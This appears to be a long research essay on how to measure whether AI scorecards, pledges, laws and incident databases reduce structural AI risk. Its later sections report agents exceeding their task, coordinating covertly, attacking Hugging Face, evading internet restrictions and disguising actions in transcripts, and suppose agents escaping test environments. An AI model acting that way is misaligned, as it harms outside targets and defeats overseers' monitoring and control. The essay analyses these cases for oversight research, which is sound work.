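Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the hospitalization finding in support.

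Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the original study using data from 1983 to 2009 instead of only 1995 to 1999. Southern California had suffered a severe salmonella outbreak, and hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994, four years before grading began. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

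Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced relative to central and northern California, though not to the rest of Southern California. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removed any evidence of an effect on hospital admissions. The critics have the stronger case, because although the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties after 1998, that cannot explain a decline that began earlier.

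Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores or the response of customers, so the Los Angeles grades may have changed conduct without detectably improving health. The evidence from New York is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared infections in the city with those in the rest of the state before and after grading. That study also depends on the rest of the state being a fair comparison for the city.

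This problem is much harder for AI scorecards. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be difficult to detect. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, has no comparable group of unrated companies, and is meant to prevent an event that has never happened.

Report cards can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that publishing cardiac surgery results made patients worse off overall because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. An AI developer could similarly avoid looking for dangerous capabilities to keep alarming results off the record. The index offers some protection against this by giving low grades to companies that do little testing. Reviewers would still need to reward companies for finding and reporting problems,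 even serious ones.

### Accountability and paperwork

Some companies reject the standard itself. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that these models are a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone. Mistral came last, so its defence is partly self-interested. But the index leaves out concentration of power, which is also a structural risk, so an open developer could score poorly for increasing one danger and get no credit for reducing another.

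Critics can also point to how much of a grade a company could earn by signing and publishing things. The institute's 2025 page advised companies on how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its suggestions included completing the survey and signing the EU's code of practice. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation of this kind. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, a company that went from nothing to an A on those five would gain

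4.0 × (5 / 10) / 6 ≈ 0.33

points overall, as much as Mistral's entire score. One reviewer dismissed the safety commitments that some companies had signed as generic.

Yet publishing a policy often allows outsiders to hold a company to it. Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits make any later weakening visible, and that when one company adopts a measure, its rivals can less credibly call it impractical. The median company in their ratings scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Regulators and investors can ask the companies that scored 0% why they have no such executive.

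Scorecards may also counter a bad incentive in the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising as little as possible. Raters that reward firm commitments, such as SaferAI, give the company a reason to promise something specific. This is the strongest argument for rating written commitments, provided that someone else checks whether companies keep them.

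### Risk that arises between companies

Structural risk depends partly on how companies affect one another, so every grade could improve while the overall danger grew. Suppose one developer scores 2.7 and builds 80% of the most capable systems, and a second scores 0.5 and builds the other 20%. The first adopts stricter safeguards and raises its score to 3.0, but the extra testing slows it down, and the second developer's share rises to 50%.

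| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer's score | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Careless developer's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simple average | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Average weighted by share of systems | 2.26 | 1.75 |

The simple average rises even though the typical system now comes from a less careful developer. Weighting developers by share would catch this problem, but someone would have to decide whether to measure share by models, users or computing power.

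The choice of companies can mislead in a similar way. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though none of DeepSeek's models were among the ten most capable at the time of selection. If the institute dropped DeepSeek next time and nothing else changed, the average score would rise by about 0.10, even though DeepSeek would still be building AI.

Promises that depend on competitors are harder still to grade one company at a time. Suppose two developers each promise to pause at a dangerous threshold as long as the other does. They could both pause or both continue, depending on what each expects the other to do. Their documents are the same either way, so a reviewer would give them the same grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries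 stop at the same time, and none has committed to going first.

Raters could measure this with a different kind of table that lists, for each important safeguard, which competitors' behaviour would release a company from its promise. If one developer outside an agreement could release every company inside it, the whole field would have a weakness, even if all those companies had an A.

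## Testing whether laws, pledges and agreements lower the risk

Scorecards grade companies one at a time, whereas laws, joint pledges and treaties are meant to change the behavior of many actors at once. Researchers can judge each one by following the results chain: who adopted it, who complied with it, who behaved differently because of it, and whether the risk fell. They have counted adoptions and graded compliance. There is much less evidence on whether behavior changed, and nobody has measured the effect on the risk.

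### Who signed and who published

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing and protecting model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR counts four more that joined later.

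The Seoul terms are demanding on paper. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish the details.

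METR found that 12 companies had published safety frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and two that had published something narrower, IBM and Samsung. Adoption was therefore 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The Midas Project (2025), which tracks the Seoul promises, used a stricter test and got a lower figure. When the deadline passed in February 2025, it reported that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept their promises, and it named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. A company that publishes a framework without all the promised content can appear in METR's count and still fail The Midas Project's test.

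### Grading the White House commitments

The most detailed compliance study covers the earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

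The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. A zero meant that the team had not found enough public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without making the evidence public would have scored the same as one that broke it.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits the other results. No company met all three of the indicators, so even if the remaining five had each met two, the average would have been

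(5 × 2/3) / 16 ≈ 20.8%

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, and they received credit for a promise that hardly applied to them. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. These two patterns largely overlap, because six of the first seven signatories belong to the forum. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average, which suggests that signing early did little by itself.

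### Whether signing changed anything

A compliance score does not show what a company would have done without the promise. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. A company that already advertises its product's strengths can keep that part of its promise without changing its behaviour.

The study has no earlier score for comparison. Its automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so companies may have taken some of the credited actions before signing. Suppose a company met 16 of the 30 indicators at the end of 2024 and had already met 14 of them in June 2023. Its compliance score would be 53%, but signing could account for at most two indicators.

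Researchers could reduce this problem by applying the same criteria to archived documents from before July 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. However, companies would still have a reason to take credit in these reports.

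The scoring also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. This is a defensible way to apply vague wording consistently in a study of compliance, but a study of risk would also need to count the conduct that increases risk.

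### Pause pledges

A pledge to pause is the clearest example of a promise that should reduce structural risk, because it would require a company to stop while its rivals might continue. These pledges weakened as more companies published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that four of those five had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

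| Company | Framework that the institute reviewed | What happened to the pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | The company will now consider a pause, depending partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The company may adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' releases |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The pause commitments in earlier versions no longer have any effect |
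| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | The company has retreated from its earlier commitments |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No retreat reported, but the company says a model's benefits may outweigh the risks that a test finds |

The number of frameworks grew steadily over this period, and the newer documents are longer and cover more topics, so any of these counts would have looked like progress. Detecting the change required comparing what each version obliged the company to do when a model crossed a threshold.

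Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, so it has promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its thresholds. On paper, this pledge is firmer than those of several companies that have done far more safety work, but Mistral has not published any thresholds, so nobody can say when the pledge would apply.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to specify safeguards for each level of capability. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this requirement.

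The change was less abrupt than it seems. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards in a much less extreme case, when another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic starts with less protection and adds more only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

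Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what its competitors do, including to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It now treats protection against theft by the most capable states as a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also removed its lower threshold for automated AI research, which a model would have reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model would reach the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In return, Anthropic now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its overall risk.

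Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not rule out serious danger, but the results did not prove it either. Governments had acted slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world would be no safer.

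That last argument is a claim about structural risk, and it may be right. Testing it would require estimating how far Anthropic would fall behind during a pause and how much worse its rivals would behave if they led, neither of which Anthropic has measured. Anthropic could produce both estimates most easily, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Another reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made this argument. A strong pledge could therefore have made the company less honest in its risk assessments, an example of Goodhart's law. If the argument is correct, the weaker policy might produce better information about the danger while doing less to prevent it.

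Outside reactions were mixed. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but came to think that openly admitting the policy's limits was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credited the company with honesty, but read the new version as basically giving up on hard barriers to releasing a model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A reader replied on LessWrong that earlier writing about such commitments had included delaying development if necessary, without the condition that others delay too.

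The dispute matters for any estimate of what the world lost. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would develop a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready. If the company would have honoured its pledge in one such case out of ten, the pledge would have caused a pause with a probability of

0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

If the company would have honoured the pledge in six cases out of ten, the probability would have been 18%. People outside the company don't know which figure is closer, and even those inside can't be sure. Williams and Freund already considered a pause unlikely, so they saw a smaller loss than people who had taken the pledge as binding.

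It is also unclear whether Anthropic's retreat influenced other companies. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The current Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks date from April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change, which fits that view. But OpenAI's dates from April 2025, ten months before the change. Anthropic had already broadened its own escape clause in October 2024, so either company could have influenced the other, or all four could have responded to the same competition.

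### Measuring the race

If competition explains the weaker pledges, researchers should try to measure competition directly. The simplest indicator is the time between a company's releases. It is public and easy to calculate, but it can shrink because a company has split one large upgrade into several small ones, or because AI has made its engineers faster. Neither necessarily means the company is taking more risks to keep up.

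It would be more informative to look at whether companies react to each other. Suppose a rival releases 12 models a year at random times. The chance that it releases at least one within seven days of any given date is

1 − e^(−12 × 7/365) ≈ 21%

If a rival followed half of a company's releases with its own within a week, the timing would probably not be a coincidence. But both companies might be aiming for the same conference, so researchers would have to exclude dates that both had other reasons to choose.

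Time spent on testing is more directly related to the danger. A useful record would give the dates when a company first used a model internally, when outside testers got access and finished, and when the model was released to the public. The total number of days can mislead, because automated tests can do more in a week than people once did in a month. It also matters whether the testers finished in time to affect the decision to release the model.

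Anthropic reports that its laboratory trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a new model every three, the results apply to a model three generations old. If the trial were cut to six months but new models came every two, the results would still be three generations behind. The ratio of trial length to release interval is therefore a better sign of pressure than either alone.

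The further ahead of its rivals a company is, the more time it can spend on precautions without losing its lead. A company that needs three months for thorough testing can do it and stay ahead if its lead is five months, but not if it is two. The Future of Life Institute has used past rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, to see how long companies stayed near the front. Researchers could use the same kind of data to record how long rivals take to match each new best score.

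The length of the leading company's lead is an imperfect indicator of racing. Different tests rank different companies first, and a company may have a better model that it has not released. A lead can also shrink because the leader paused for safety reasons and its rivals caught up, which would be a sign of less racing by the leader. A long lead is not clearly good, since it concentrates power in one company and may make its rivals more reckless.

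Clauses about competitors are easier to track because companies publish their frameworks, and Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons of many versions. Besides listing these clauses, researchers could grade each by what a rival would have to do to trigger it. Anthropic's 2023 clause would rank as narrow and its 2024 clause as much broader. OpenAI can use its current clause only if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of others.

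This kind of tracking has to be continuous because policies are revised often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the 29 months up to version 3.0, and four more in the four and a half months after it. A yearly scorecard would miss most of these. However, counting revisions doesn't show whether the policy got stricter or looser, since a company might tighten one safeguard in one revision and relax another in the next.

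### What the 2026 pauses show

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two companies that had weakened their pledges paused some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training models through trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments and a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

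In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work at short notice and survive, which weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. They also show that the text of a pledge is a poor guide to what developers will do, since someone reading the 2026 frameworks strictly would not have expected several pauses within a few months.

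The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence that the old pledges would have worked. The pledges concerned a model's capabilities and were supposed to take effect before anything went wrong. The pauses came after incidents, when both companies had to repair their own controls and faced public criticism for the failures. A company in that position may save money by pausing. Pausing because a well-behaved model has become too capable would be much harder to justify to investors.

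No agreement required the companies' rivals to pause either. Whether the pauses reduced the danger depends partly on what those rivals did in the meantime, which researchers could study by comparing the rivals' release dates and training schedules before and during each pause. The effect on exposure is probably small, because a two-week halt delays a system by at most about two weeks, and by less if engineers use the time to prepare the next run. Improvements a company makes to its safeguards during the pause may matter more than the delay.

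A coordinated pause would be a stronger test, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' proposals do not define what would start the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Researchers would need all three defined before they could say whether anyone had complied.

### Estimating the effect of a law

Laws are easier to evaluate than pledges because they take effect on known dates and apply to only some developers. The main rules for advanced AI are at different stages. Mondaq (April 2026) gives the starting date for New York's law, and The National Law Review (July 2026) describes the postponement of some European duties.

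| Rule | Status | What it adds for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, internal reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Requirements for frameworks that largely repeat California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force or due to take effect | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
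| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with those for high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for both developers and the organisations that use AI |

The standard method for laws that begin at different times is called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change among those the law covers and subtract the change among those it does not. Suppose that large developers disclose 8 of 20 safety practices before a law and 15 after it, while smaller developers outside its scope go from 4 to 7. The estimated effect is

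(15 − 8) − (7 − 4) = 4 practices

Comparing how much large and smaller developers changed shows the law's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Smaller developers may copy the large ones, which would make the law seem less effective than it is. Large developers may also face growing pressure from customers or insurers, which would make it seem more effective.

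State laws are a weaker natural experiment for AI than for hospitals or restaurants. Researchers can compare a state that regulates hospitals with a neighbour that does not because each hospital operates in one place, whereas an AI developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. A developer that writes a framework for California has already met most of New York's requirements, and people in states without any law also benefit. An evaluator who compared California with Texas would therefore find no difference, even if California's law had changed how every large developer behaved.

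Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones avoids this problem but leaves very few cases. If a law covered five of nine developers, the chance that those five would all improve more than the other four by luck alone would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine. A large and consistent effect could therefore be detectable even among so few companies. But one uncovered developer that improved a great deal would make the result much less clear. Legislators also choose whom to cover for reasons that may affect the outcome.

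A law's effect is best measured from a baseline taken before legislators were likely to pass it. Companies published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, so an evaluator who took the baseline the week before a law began would include those improvements in it and underestimate the law's effect. Europe has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, so researchers still have time to record how hospitals, employers and public offices supervise AI before those duties begin.

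Illinois may offer the best test of a single requirement, the yearly audit, since neither of the other two state laws includes it. Researchers could check whether audited companies correct more faults than they did before. The White House's demand that frontier developers hire safety auditors could spoil this comparison by introducing audits everywhere at about the same time.

With so few developers, evaluators will also need process tracing, which means examining one case closely for evidence that each step led to the next. The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the law had caused the change. Suppose a company delays a launch and an investigator thinks it equally likely that the law was or was not the cause. An internal memo that gives a legal duty as the reason might turn up in 30% of cases where the law was the cause and 2% of cases where it was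 not. Finding the memo would raise the probability from 50% to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 94%

Failing to find such a memo would lower the probability that the law was decisive only to about 42%, because most companies would not leave one even if the law had been decisive.

Besides the RSP, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, close to the definition in the three state laws. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP leaves out. This is strong evidence that the law changed what Anthropic wrote. Showing that it changed how the company trains or releases models would require different evidence, such as a launch the company delayed or a safeguard it added because of the new rules.

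### Ozone and nuclear weapons

A treaty's effect is easier to test when someone can measure the harm it is meant to reduce. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists could check almost every step between the agreement and its effect on the ozone layer. Governments reported how much of each chemical their industries produced, and instruments around the world measured how much was in the air and how thick the ozone layer was.

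Independent measurement also exposed cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A compliance study based on official reports would have missed the violation, and a study of AI companies' public documents could likewise miss a broken promise.

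Scientists understood the chemistry, so they could also estimate what would have happened without the ozone treaty. They put the higher emissions into a model of the atmosphere and calculated how much more ozone would have disappeared. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers, governments and markets could produce a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate in the same way what would have happened without a particular law or pledge.

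Nuclear arms control had no measure of whether it lowered the risk of nuclear war. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Until visits stopped in 2020, inspectors could verify compliance in some detail by visiting bases and comparing what they found with the other side's declarations. But there was no nuclear war in the years before the treaty either, so the absence of war while it was in force cannot show how much the limit reduced the risk.

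Experts could not even be sure whether cutting warheads raised or lowered the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Fewer warheads would probably mean fewer deaths in a war, but if arsenals were very small, one side might be tempted to strike first in the hope of destroying all of the other's weapons. Supporters of arms control had to argue from theories of deterrence and from past crises.

An AI catastrophe resembles nuclear war in this respect, but the risk is harder to measure. Two hostile governments can agree to count warheads, whereas Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold. Gradual disempowerment is more like ozone loss because it would develop over years and leave time to react, but researchers have not agreed on a measure of it comparable to the thickness of the ozone layer.

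Negotiators could choose to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in a single training run. Inspectors might then establish whether each side kept to the limit. Negotiators would still have to argue that the limit reduces the danger, and that link would weaken over time because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power. Even if every party complied, the treaty could therefore protect people less each year unless the parties kept lowering the limit.

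## Incidents and near misses as evidence

When disasters are too rare to count, safety engineers often count smaller failures instead. Airlines have many more engine faults and near collisions than crashes, and factories have many more minor injuries than deaths. If small failures have the same causes as large ones, a fall in small failures suggests that large ones have become less likely too. Several databases already record many AI failures, so researchers could apply the same reasoning to AI catastrophes.

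### The accident pyramid

The best-known version of this idea is a pyramid that H. W. Heinrich drew from insurance data in the 1930s. As *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes it, 300 of every 330 accidents cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. A later version has 600 unsafe acts at the base, then 30 near misses, ten minor injuries and one major injury.

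Changes in the rate of harmless accidents are easier to detect than changes in the rate of serious ones because harmless accidents are more common. If accidents happen independently, a yearly count of *n* typically varies by about √n through chance. A count of 300 harmless accidents varies by about 17, or 6%, so if a factory halved that number, the change would be clear within a year. A count of one major injury varies by about one, so a year without any is very weak evidence that safety has improved.

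But the inference from small failures to large ones depends on a second quantity:

rate of disasters = rate of small failures × chance that a small failure becomes a disaster

Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments ten times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 1%. If better safeguards cut escapes to five a year, but more capable agents raise the chance per escape to 1 in 250, the yearly risk doubles to about 2% even though the number of incidents has halved.

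Small and large failures may also have different causes. Drying the floors of a chemical plant, for example, reduces sprained ankles but doesn't make its tanks less likely to explode. Dunlop's *Beyond the Safety Triangle* summarises Andrew Hale's argument that the assumption of shared causes is invalid, and his recommendation to concentrate on the scenarios that could end in a major disaster.

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang used airline records to test whether incidents can stand in for deaths in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Among large US airlines between 1990 and early 1996, those with more non-fatal incidents per departure had a slightly lower passenger death risk. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. With so few airlines, these correlations could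 be due to chance, but they don't support using incidents as a stand-in for deaths. The trend over time was also misleading, because the large domestic airlines' rate of reported incidents and accidents doubled from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s while their passengers' death risk fell by a factor of three.

Deaths are a poor guide to the safety of individual airlines because fatal accidents are so rare. The long-established national airlines that Barnett and Wang compared had only 15 in 44.7 million flights over ten years. USAir's passengers faced five times the risk of passengers on the other airlines, but luck alone would produce an imbalance that large about 11% of the time, and in the previous decade USAir had been about five times safer than the rest. Barnett and Wang still want safety professionals to study every incident, because they can learn how to prevent the next one even if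 the number of incidents doesn't measure risk.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms from AI systems in use, and is modeled on databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it. Its incident numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

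Part of any increase in recorded incidents comes from the editors' own work. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that they added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton had counted 108 for the three months to January and 109 for the three months to April. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. That one search accounts for more than a third of the rise over the previous quarter. Some of the added incidents were also old, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

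The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, automates the search for cases in news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 cases, more than ten times as many as the other database.

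The OECD total is larger partly because it includes hazards. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents (actual harms) from hazards (potential dangers). Of 17 entries from the first two days of December that the monitor's software had classified, nine were hazards, and seven of those were essentially warnings. One was Elon Musk saying in interviews that AI could threaten humanity, and another was the Greek prime minister telling students about faked videos. More speeches about AI's dangers could therefore raise the total even if no AI system did anything unusual.

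### When incidents double and use triples

A reported count depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

Suppose people use an AI system a million times in one year and three million times in the next, and reported incidents rise from 100 to 200. Reported incidents per million uses fall from 100 to about 67, so each use seems a third safer. This assumes people report the same share of incidents in both years, which may not be true.

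| Share of incidents reported | Actual incidents, first year | Actual incidents, second year | Change per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000 | 2,000 | Falls by a third |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Falls by two-thirds |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 1,000 | 4,000 | Rises by a third |

The same 200 reports could come from a system that has become much safer or one that has become more dangerous, and neither database collects the figures needed to tell which. The OECD publishes incidents as a share of AI news. This share has fallen, but that could be because journalists wrote more about AI for other reasons, such as a new product or a stock market boom.

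The total number of incidents may be a better measure of catastrophe risk than the rate per use, even if that rate is correct. A traveller choosing an airline cares about the risk per flight, but the world needs to know the chance that any use of AI will cause a catastrophe. If every incident had the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe, the first row of the table would represent a doubling of the total risk, even though each use had become safer.

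For failures that arise from interactions between systems, the number of uses may also be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Going from 1,000 agents to 3,000 raises the number of pairs that could interact from about 500,000 to about 4.5 million, so three times as many agents form about nine times as many pairs.

### Which recorded incidents are structural

Few of the recorded incidents look structural. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project that used a language model to sort 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk. The project places competitive dynamics and the concentration of power under socioeconomic and environmental harms. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows at most three incidents a year in that whole category between 2015 and 2025. The project has not yet validated the sorting systematically, but even a large error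 rate would leave the category small.

Atherton's batch of 148 cases includes 27 of scams and impersonation and only five under employment, pricing and similar economic harms. In one of those five, a good candidate for a structural incident, petrol stations in California allegedly used the same pricing software to coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, the software may have worked as its customers wanted, and drivers still paid more. The database dates the case to June 2022, four years before it appeared there.

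The categories describe the harm and seldom the incentives behind it, so the low count does not show that structural causes are rare. The Uber crash of 2018 would be filed under self-driving cars, even though engineers had switched off the emergency brake partly to look good beside competitors. Editors could add three questions to every record: whether several organisations' systems contributed, whether each system worked as intended, and whether anyone had shortened a test or removed a safeguard to keep up with a rival. The third question often could not be answered from public reports.

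### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best-documented case for asking these questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

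Some tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of those. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them.

The case is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone asking them to, and on a scale far beyond laboratory games with two to five players. Agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked ruining their own results to gather information for the others. Together they reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think even very long-running single agents probably could not have reached.

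The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Keeping agents apart would lower the first percentage but might not lower the second, which is better evidence of what agents will do once they meet.

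The investigation's scope and evidence limit the wider conclusions it can support. It did not examine whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these readers as often unreliable. The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either, because the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300.

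The case provides much less evidence about competitive pressure. None of the seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on concerned deadlines, rivals or the decision to run the test with the safeguards it had. The pauses in training after the attack do not show whether haste contributed to it. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, two months before the attack. If staff knew at the time, investigators could ask why the tests went ahead and whether a launch date influenced that decision. If nobody knew, poor monitoring would be a better explanation than a decision to take the risk.

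The AI Incident Database records a similar failure in late October, when agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it less likely that the problem was limited to OpenAI.

A simple count would give the Hugging Face attack the same weight as a scam from Atherton's batch in which someone used a fake picture of a missing puppy to collect money for a vet. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. By Hale's reasoning, a single event like this deserves more attention than hundreds of scams because it is closer to a scenario that could end in disaster.

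### Losing influence without an incident

Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event to record. An incident needs a date and a recognisable harm, but people could lose influence through thousands of decisions that each seemed sensible. The monitor could classify such a loss as a hazard, but only if a journalist reported it.

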